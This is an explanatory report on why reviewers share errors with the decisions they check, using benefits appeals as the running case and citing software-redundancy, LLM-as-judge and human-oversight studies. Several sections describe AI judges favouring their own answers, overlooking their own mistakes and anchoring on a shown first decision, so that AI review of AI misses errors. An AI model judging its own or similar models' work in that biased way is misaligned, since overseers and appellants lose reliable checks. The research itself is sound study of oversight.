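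The versions were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Versions from the two universities failed on the same inputs, so shared teaching doesn't explain the result. In one shared fault, more than one programmer checking whether three points lay on a straight line forgot that the angle measured at one of the points could be 180 degrees as well as 0. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to ambiguous specifications, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from ambiguity. Some parts of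 the problem were ones that competent people tend to get wrong. Similarly, two caseworkers who have never met could both forget that back pay doesn't count as earnings.

Knight and Leveson were careful to limit their finding to the one fairly small program they studied. Advocates of multi-version software attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. The data also provide some evidence in favor of second opinions. Littlewood and colleagues recount that groups of three versions that voted on the answer were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some individual programs.

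*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Across 48 programs and a million test cases, at least two programs failed on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different agents and in different programming languages often took the same geometric shortcut, which gives the wrong circle for some sets of three points. Shared errors reduced the benefit of redundancy, but having programs vote in threes still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131.

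### Choosing a different kind of reviewer

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that the same cases are hard for both reviewers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two functions rise and fall together:

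P(both wrong) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose an automated benefit check errs on 2% of the cases that turn on arithmetic and 18% of those that turn on someone's circumstances, with equal numbers of each. A reviewer with the opposite strengths errs on 18% and 2%. Per 1,000 cases, the check makes 90 errors about circumstances and 10 about arithmetic, and the reviewer misses about two from each group. That is under 4% of the check's errors, compared with 16% for a reviewer with the same weaknesses as the check and 10% if their errors were independent.

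This is an argument for having people review AI decisions and AI review people's, since the weaknesses of people and AI probably differ more than those of two similar models. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expect that what is difficult for one method will usually be somewhat difficult for the other, so that deliberate diversity reduces the overlap in weaknesses but doesn't eliminate it.

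A different reviewer may also be less accurate. One who errs on 30% of all cases, whatever their difficulty, misses 30 of every 100 first errors. A reviewer similar to the first decision-maker would miss 16 if half the cases had a 2% chance of error and half had 18%, but 53 if 5% of cases always failed. An agency therefore needs some idea of which cases produce its first errors before it can choose sensibly between an accurate reviewer and an independent one.

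### Three reviewers and 6,750 appeals

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions, of which 5,000 are wrong. People appeal 2,000 of the wrong decisions and 4,750 of the correct ones. Wrong decisions make up about 30% of the 6,750 appeals, six times their share of all decisions. The agency could give these appeals to any of three reviewers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
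| Catch rate | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| False-reversal rate | 10% | 10% | about 35% |
| Wrong decisions reversed | 1,800 | 600 | 600 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 475 | 475 | 1,675 |
| Reversal rate | 34% | 16% | 34% |
| Net change in correct decisions | +1,325 | +125 | −1,075 |

A and C each reverse 2,275 decisions, but A is an excellent reviewer, while C makes the agency's decisions less accurate overall and would do better to choose appeals at random. B catches as many errors as C and makes far fewer new ones. Someone who compared only reversal rates would miss these differences and conclude that A and C were equally generous and B was strict.

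*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a milder form of C's problem. Models reviewing their own answers detected errors at the highest rate of any arrangement in the experiment, but they also rejected 35% of correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

The reversal rate depends on three unknowns, w, c and f. If 30% of appeals concern wrong decisions, A's and C's reversal rate of 34% is consistent with any catch rate from 0 to 100%. A low reversal rate is a little more informative because it limits how high the catch rate can be. B reverses 1,075 decisions, so even if all of those reversals were right, it caught at most 54% of the 2,000 errors. But calculating this limit requires knowing roughly how many of the appealed decisions were wrong, which an agency rarely knows.

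The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. If only 5% of wrongly treated people appealed, the same share as everyone else, A would receive 250 wrong decisions and 4,750 correct ones. A's reversal rate would fall from 34% to 14% with no change in how well A judges cases.

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why a society would let people choose whether to appeal. Litigants often know something about whether the decision was wrong, and an appeals process uses that knowledge cheaply because the tribunal sees only some of the cases. In this example, if A reviewed all 100,000 adverse decisions, A would correct 4,500 errors but wrongly reverse 9,500 correct decisions, doubling the number of errors from 5,000 to 10,000. If A reviews only the appeals, the number falls to 3,675. These totals weigh a wrongly paid benefit and a wrongly stopped one equally,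 though, and a claimant who can't pay the rent may reasonably object.

Even A leaves 3,200 people with wrong decisions, and 3,000 of them never appealed. Successful appeals are therefore limited evidence of the quality of first decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta about content moderation, argues that a platform should treat reversals as a minimum for its wrongful removals and never as an estimate of the total. If a share ε of the R reversals were mistaken, the platform made at least (1 − ε)R wrongful removals. About 21% of A's 2,275 reversals are mistaken, which gives a minimum of 1,800, while the true figure is 5,000.

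The minimum holds only if the reviewer judged the same evidence by the same standard, so reversals that rest on new documents don't count. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a blind spot shared by the first system and the reviewer reduces reversals and hides the problem. A fall in reversals is therefore not in itself an improvement. If the agency replaced A with B, reversals would drop by 1,200 without any change in the first decisions, but the agency could present this in a press release as evidence that those decisions had improved.

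### Where shared errors come from

Reviewers can share errors for at least six reasons. Only the first two require AI on both sides.

| What they share | How it could keep Ms Hale's benefit stopped |
|---|---|
| The same model | One system makes the check and reviews it, and it ignores payment dates both times |
| The same training data | Two different models have learned from old files in which the payroll total was nearly always right |
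| The same case file | The reviewer sees the 1,800 euros in the payroll file and never receives the payslips |
| The same reading of the rule | Both count back pay as May earnings |
| Sight of the first decision | The reviewer reads "over the limit" first and then looks for confirmation |
| The same incentives | The agency rewards both for closing files quickly |

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined decision-makers whose systems share components. On standard fairness tests, shared training data reliably made the same individuals fail under every system. The results for a shared underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it to each task. Buying the reviewer from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and neither a different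 model family nor a different style of prompt removed the shared errors.

The six causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found two kinds of AI judge making errors in the same places. Literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training could all have contributed, and the data were insufficient to separate them. An agency needs to know the cause to fix the problem, but not to detect the overlap. Knight and Leveson, for example, ran their statistical test on the pattern of failures alone.

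Seeing the first decision differs mathematically from the others because it breaks Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that two reviewers' errors are independent on any single case, so that errors overlap only because cases differ. A reviewer who has read a wrong answer is more likely to give that answer than one who has not. The chance that both get the case wrong then exceeds θ(x)², and even the Eckhardt–Lee formula is too optimistic. Automation bias has this effect on people who review a model's decisions, and Haiku's drop from 803 to 762 correct answers suggests that models can be vulnerable too.

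The same incentives can affect both a person's decisions and a model's. An agency under pressure to cut spending may tell its caseworkers to refuse doubtful claims and write the same preference into the instructions of the model that reviews appeals. Both will then tend to fail people with incomplete papers or unusual circumstances. Switching the appeal between a person and a model won't change that.

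### How new evidence breaks the dependence

Multi-version programs all receive the same input, but a person who appeals can change what the reviewer receives. Suppose everyone appeals in the earlier example of 100 first errors from the group in which 5% of cases always fail. In 50 of these cases, failure is certain because the record is wrong. If 40 of those 50 people attach documents that correct the record, and the reviewer reads them, their cases become ordinary ones with a 5.3% chance of error. The reviewer then misses the errors in the ten cases without documents, about two of the 40 corrected cases, and two or three of the other 50. The share of first errors missed falls from 53% to 15%.

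The documents help only if the reviewer reads them. A reviewer who reads them for only ten of the 40 people misses 43% of the errors, not far below the 53% missed with no new evidence. The procedure would look the same on paper whether or not anyone read the documents, with a button for uploading them and a letter confirming their receipt.

Opening the documents may not be enough if the reviewer's fault lies in how it handles them. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran programs from the 1986 study on a slightly different input after a failure. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Ms Hale's payslips are a similar change of input. Her appeal will succeed if the reviewer's only problem was the payroll total, but a model that ignores dates will read both payslips, add them up and get 1,800 euros again.

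A little evidence from real appeals links reversals to more investigation. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), a study of AI assistance for e-commerce appeals, compared 19 cases that ended in a reversal with eight that did not. The reversals involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, such as checks of particular facts, compared with 2.0 for the others. With only 27 cases, the difference is suggestive at best. The causation may also run the other way, because a reviewer who already suspects a mistake has more reason to keep looking.

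## Experiments in which AI models check AI models

Language models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, but a second model can still correct some of the first one's errors. Researchers found this by testing hundreds of models, mostly with questions whose answers they already knew. An agency that buys its first system from one company and its reviewer from another may therefore find that the two share some mistakes.

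### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure the share of one model's errors that a second model would miss.

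Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers, with each marker treating its own answers as correct. A marker that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will count the wrong answer as right, and the markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

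*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of overlap between models that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Here is an invented example with five questions, each with options A to D.

| Question | Right answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | C | C | C | Yes |
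| 3 | B | B | D | No |
| 4 | D | A | D | No |
| 5 | A | C | C | Yes, and both are wrong |

The models give the same answer on three of the five questions, so their observed agreement is 0.60. Each is right 60% of the time. Two independent models with that accuracy would both be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of questions and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In a third of the latter cases they would happen to pick the same wrong option, which adds about 0.05. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.41. CAPA divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

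κ = (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.32.

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and the maximum is 1. If Model 2 had answered B to question 5, both models would still be wrong, but the score would fall to about −0.02. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each answer is right and gives 0.17 in both cases. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Ms Hale's appeal has only two possible outcomes, so two wrong rulings on it are always the same, and CAPA and error consistency give the same score when computed from the answers alone.

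Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Both studies found that overlap increases with capability, at least among models released by early 2025.

Newer models still tend to fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a calculation from how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.3%. Some of the 17 may have wrong answer keys. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates.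 It acknowledges that wrong answer keys could explain this correlation, as could similar training text and quirks of the questions.

### Choosing a reviewer from another family

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether choosing a reviewer from a different model family helps. They had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with a second kind of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

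Their formula helps explain why. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a first decision-maker and a reviewer each err on 20% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of cases, so the reviewer misses 49% of the first decision-maker's errors. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 41%. A reviewer that errs on only 15% of cases also misses 41%, with the correlation still at 0.36. Switching to a reviewer from another model family therefore helps about as much as five percentage points of accuracy, and an agency could easily lose that benefit by choosing a weaker model. Among the pairs of models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

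### Models reviewing their own work

Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that AI judges favoured longer answers, their own answers and whichever answer came first. The bias based on answer order has almost disappeared. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), none of the five language models from 2026 showed it, though wordiness still swayed all five.

Self-preference remains a problem, but it is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the author's name is not much of a safeguard. The strength of the bias varies.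 In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), all the tested models that judge text about images favoured their own outputs, but GPT-4o only slightly.

AI judges also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong. Even after controlling for accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

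Models also overlook their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects a mistake in its own answer and the identical mistake supplied by a user. The difference is the "self-correction blind spot", roughly the share of errors that a model would correct if a user supplied them but leaves in its own answers. It was 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) gives the average for 14 open models without extended reasoning as 64.5%. Inserting a word such as "However" after the mistake led models to correct more, which suggests that they had the ability but didn't use it. The blind spot may therefore be smaller in newer models whose training includes many examples of self-correction.

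A model reviewing an appeal would normally start a new session and read the first decision as outside text. Song tested whether a new session helps a model find errors in its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model found 28% of the errors when it reviewed the text in the original session and 27% in a new session. A second review in the original session found 23% and raised more false alarms. Song had to exclude one run because its records were unreliable, so small differences mean little. Planted errors also overstate how well a model reviews its own work, because the errors it makes naturally may come from gaps in its knowledge that a new session would not fill.

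### Showing the reviewer the first decision

An appeal file usually contains the decision under challenge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reviewer sees that decision. Their data came from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. A small AI classifier had sorted 441 messages into three categories and got 222 wrong by human judgment. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, then classified them again.

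| Instructions to GPT-4.1 | Wrong labels corrected, first label hidden | Wrong labels corrected, first label shown | Right labels changed, first label hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48 of 222 (22%) | 25 of 222 (11%) | 52 of 219 (24%) |
| Reason step by step | 82 of 222 (37%) | 50 of 222 (23%) | 70 of 219 (32%) |
| Disregard earlier assessments | 66 of 222 (30%) | 50 of 222 (23%) | 56 of 219 (26%) |

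Showing GPT-4.1 the wrong label halved its corrections under the standard instructions. Telling it only that the message was a revision had almost no effect. The label came with an attempt number, which may explain part of the effect, but the label is the most likely cause.

Prompts that asked for a more careful or independent decision helped, as did hiding the label, and combining the two worked best. Step-by-step reasoning with the label hidden corrected more than three times as many errors as standard instructions with the label shown, but it also changed more correct decisions to wrong ones. Under standard instructions with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 errors and introduced 52, making the classifications slightly worse overall. With step-by-step reasoning, it corrected 12 more errors than it introduced.

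Showing the first decision might lead the reviewing model to uphold correct decisions as well as wrong ones. The experiment did not measure the effect on correct decisions, because the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label for the 219 correctly classified messages. Its accuracy on those messages fell from 76% to 68%. The instruction to disregard earlier assessments removed that loss.

Scores have a similar effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave eight models 20 texts to grade, sometimes with a random earlier score below the pass mark. Seven of the eight graded lower when they saw that score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the texts 22 percentage points less often and GPT-4.1 14 points less often, while Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore the score on one of these tasks, the drop did not shrink. A confidence figure in a caseworker's file, such as "95% confident",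 could sway a model in the same way, although it carries some information, unlike the random scores.

Verdicts on other cases can also affect a review. In *AMEL* (2026), earlier judgments in a conversation shifted a model's later ones, and the shift depended mainly on whether the earlier judgments were favourable or unfavourable. An agency should therefore start a new session for each appeal.

*Judge AI* (2026) changed the model's assigned role instead of the case file. A GPT model acting as an appeal judge might lean towards upholding convictions because most appeals fail. When the researchers asked it to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court was right, it disagreed with the court much more often in cases where precedent called for a reversal. It still usually agreed where precedent supported the court. But in the scholar role, the model also began to agree with the conviction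 more often when the researchers described the defendant sympathetically, which should not have mattered.

### Appeals that bring new claims

The reviewers in these experiments had no new evidence to consider. In *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models decided refunds, insurance claims and similar requests using written criteria and a verified fact sheet. In 130 requests, one required item was missing, so the right decision was to refuse. After a refusal, the customer falsely claimed to have the missing item, for example by saying that a receipt was attached. The same model then decided the request again. The table gives its false-reversal rate.

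| Model | Claim sent as a reply to the refusal | Same claim in a written appeal, new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no reasoning | 85% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning | 14% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | 37% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 44% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 22% | 2% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, no reasoning | 80% | 47% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning | 95% | 72% |
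| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning | 0% | 0% |

Most of these models made the mistake of treating an unverified statement as a fact, especially when it came as a new message. They were not simply giving in to pressure, because polite insistence and emotional appeals almost never worked. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model tested, never made this mistake, although it had also helped select the test cases.

A reviewer that accepts every claim would have a perfect catch rate, so a good reviewer must also resist false claims. But safeguards against false claims can harm honest people. Yao and colleagues added an instruction to treat everything the customer writes as unverified. This cut wrong approvals after a refusal to about 5% or less for three of the four smaller model families. However, the instruction also led Claude Haiku 5.5 to discount real confirmations. With reasoning on, it approved 75% of requests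 instead of 97% when the missing item arrived in a message headed as an update to the verified record.

If an agency gave its reviewing model such an instruction, it might disregard Ms Hale's payslips. Yao and colleagues recommend that a separate system check new evidence and add it to the record before the model decides. The model could then rely on the record, but whether Ms Hale got a hearing would depend on whoever did the checking.

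### Tests on real appeals

The test most like a working appeal system comes from Amazon, where sellers can appeal restrictions on their accounts. After a first-level reviewer rejects an appeal, a specialist reviews the rejection. *Reviewing the Reviewer* measured how often an AI system reached the same result as the specialist. The first-level reviewers seem to have been people, so the AI system was reviewing human decisions.

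Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the specialist in 70.8% of cases when it had to approve or reject. Letting it request more information raised agreement to 87.5%, partly because the researchers counted a justified request as agreement. Pasting similar past cases into the file lowered agreement to 63%. The full system, which broke past cases down into the checks reviewers had made and the evidence they had used, reached 95.8%. These percentages come from only about 25 test cases.

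In live use, the system agreed with the specialist in 132 of 136 cases. The specialists reversed 48 rejections. The system reversed 47 of those and none that the specialists upheld. If the specialists were always right, its catch rate would be 98% and its false-reversal rate zero, far better than GPT-4.1's results on the messaging data. The Amazon system also had records of successful reviews to learn from and could ask for evidence.

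Legal appeals may be harder. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent legal provisions. Models have improved considerably since then, but an agency would still need to check their citations.

### When a second model or a panel helps

An agency could also put several models on a panel and let them vote. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much information as

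n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could exceed about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous panel would be weaker evidence against an appellant than it sounds.

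But a panel of AI judges can help even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 model and prompt configurations to check product data. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern in 17 models that answer questions about images, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

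Chen's results explain some of the disagreement. When the models were equally good, a mixed group did better than repeated answers from one model, but combining models rarely beat the single best one. An agency choosing between two equally accurate reviewers should therefore probably pick the one whose errors differ more from the first system's.

Making the second model work differently can also reduce shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into precise logical specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same meaning 10.1% of the time on one benchmark and 25.2% on another. Using two different languages reduced these rates to 5.7% and 21.9%. Similarly, a benefits agency could have the first system compare monthly totals and the reviewer rebuild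 a claimant's earnings from individual payments, which might expose the misdated wages in Ms Hale's file.

### From test questions to appeals

Most of these experiments give every model the same complete question. They therefore leave out errors that come from a faulty record, such as Ms Hale's payroll file, which leads them to understate shared errors. But they also leave out the evidence that people add on appeal, and this may lead them to overstate shared errors.

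The mix of cases also differs. Benchmarks measure overlap across all questions, but a reviewer mostly handles decisions that someone has chosen to challenge. The messaging experiment is more informative here than a leaderboard because it tested the reviewer separately on known errors and on correct decisions. However, its exact rates are specific to one older model and one task, so an agency would have to repeat the test with its own reviewer and cases.

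Such a test needs cases with known correct answers, which real appeals rarely provide. Researchers usually measure agreement with a human specialist instead, but the specialist may make the same mistakes as the first reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform's second review uses the same policy, training and tools as the system it checks, so a reversal is the platform's own admission of error rather than independent proof of one. A model that agreed with Amazon's specialists in every case would also repeat any mistakes they made in reading the rules.

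Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Ms Hale earned more than 1,200 euros in May" and "Ms Hale earned 1,200 euros or less in May". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whatever she actually earned. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It would not help Ms Hale if both models relied on the payroll total, because both would accept the first statement and reject the second.

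## Experiments with human reviewers and with people who appeal

In a sign-off review, a person can correct a model's draft only by disagreeing with it. People in experiments often disagree with AI advice, but not always when it is wrong, and a wrong suggestion can make them miss errors they would have caught alone. Few of these experiments involve real appeals. Most test people who use a model's advice to make a first decision, so they are better evidence of how a draft influences people than of how reviewers treat new documents.

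### Wrong suggestions on benefits questions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit for low-income households, but don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100% by choosing which suggestions would be wrong.

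The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%, but the effect of each suggestion depended on whether it was right. The table shows the share of correct answers to the 35 questions on which at least some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
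| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting about a third of the hard questions wrong even when the suggestion was right. They could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and caseworkers reported following about 70% of its suggestions regardless of its quality.

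These figures imply that a draft must reach a minimum accuracy to be useful. If a suggestion is right with probability q, caseworkers answer an easy question correctly with probability 0.854q + 0.297(1 − q). That exceeds the 75% they achieve alone only if q is above 81%. On hard questions, where caseworkers do badly alone, a suggestion helps if it is right more than 17% of the time.

The catch rate depends on how accurate the drafts are on wrong first decisions. Suppose the drafting model misses 53% of them, as a similar reviewer did in the earlier example where 5% of cases always fail. If caseworkers respond to drafts as they did to the chatbot, they will catch about 56 of every 100 wrong decisions in easy cases, compared with 75 if they work alone. In hard cases they will catch 39 instead of 22. Drafts could therefore make a caseworker more likely to overlook Ms Hale's misdated wages but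 less likely to misapply an obscure rule.

This calculation is rough because an appeal usually has two possible outcomes, whereas these questions had four or five options, and only four of the questions were easy. The researchers also asked caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could check a wrong suggestion only against their own knowledge.

### Checking a draft against the documents

A model's suggestion is easier to check if it comes with evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using debt cases in which the person being sued never responds. The creditor can then ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the claim meets certain requirements, such as not being too old. Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the passage it relied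 on, which users could open in the original file.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster. Each group made 11 evaluations of cases that the court should have rejected outright, and assisted students rejected nine while unaided students rejected eight. Each group also made 18 evaluations of cases where the creditor had asked for too much, and assisted students noticed the excess in 17 while unaided students noticed it in 11. Students wrongly found a defect serious enough for rejection in 9% of valid cases with the assistant and 18% without it.

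Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, assisted students were slightly more accurate than both the unaided students and the assistant alone. The differences between assisted students and the assistant were too small to be conclusive, but this is the pattern to expect when a person and a model make different errors.

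Unemployment officials in Colorado also treated drafts critically. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, gave eight of them a model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The officials sent 22% of the drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one. The agency's quality reviewers, who did not know how each version had been written, preferred the edited drafts to the model's originals. However, people are more likely to edit draft questions than a draft ruling, and the trial put no pressure on officials to clear a backlog.

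### What override rates leave out

Judges often override algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes the first randomised field trial of a risk score with judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not. The review finds little evidence that judges rely too much on such tools.

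*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that prison officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether inmates will reoffend, in only 3.2% of cases. Yet only about 18% of the inmates RisCanvi rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

An override rate has the same weakness as a reversal rate: it counts correct and mistaken overrides together. An official who rejected 30% of recommendations at random would look independent, but if the system was usually right, most of the recommendations they rejected would be correct.

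Overrides are more likely to help when the person has information that the model lacks. *Man and machine* describes a study in which some judges made better bail decisions than an algorithm, apparently because they used details such as aggravating circumstances well. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little. This is a reason to give the reviewer of an appeal the claimant's new documents as well as the model's draft.

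People can absorb an AI system's bias even when they often ignore its advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, compared professionals who chose alone with others advised by one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one favoured men and Germans.

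Professionals who worked alone favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it became a preference for men. Participants followed the two systems equally readily, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. They often went against the AI, choosing an applicant it graded much higher only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow an algorithm "algorithm aversion" and contrast it with automation bias. A bank could therefore point to frequent overrides by its staff while its system still made their decisions more discriminatory.

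### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws, proposals and official guidance. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people from an algorithm's mistakes.

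Policies on meaningful human involvement generally call for a person who has authority to override the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information. Officials often have that authority already, but many of their overrides make decisions worse. Explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

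Green adds that oversight can protect the organisation more than the public. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators had made mistakes, but the department's leaders had chosen a system with a very high error rate. Similarly, a benefits agency could blame a caseworker for approving a model's bad draft, even though the agency had bought the model and set the caseworker's targets.

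A central part of Green's argument is that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is plausible for predictions of whether someone will reoffend or repay a loan, because nothing in the file can settle the question. It is less convincing for facts in documents. In the default judgment experiment, the assistant saved the most time where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a date or amount. A caseworker can compare the dates on two payslips in seconds once a draft points to them. The danger for Ms Hale is that a draft will cite the payroll total, which is misleading but easy to confirm.

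### Time, workload and the cost of disagreeing

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each default judgment request, according to Worledge and colleagues. The average file has about 55 pages, and the research assistants who prepared the study's reference answers took 14 minutes per case. The court had granted every request in a random sample of 92, although six had defects that should have led to rejection.

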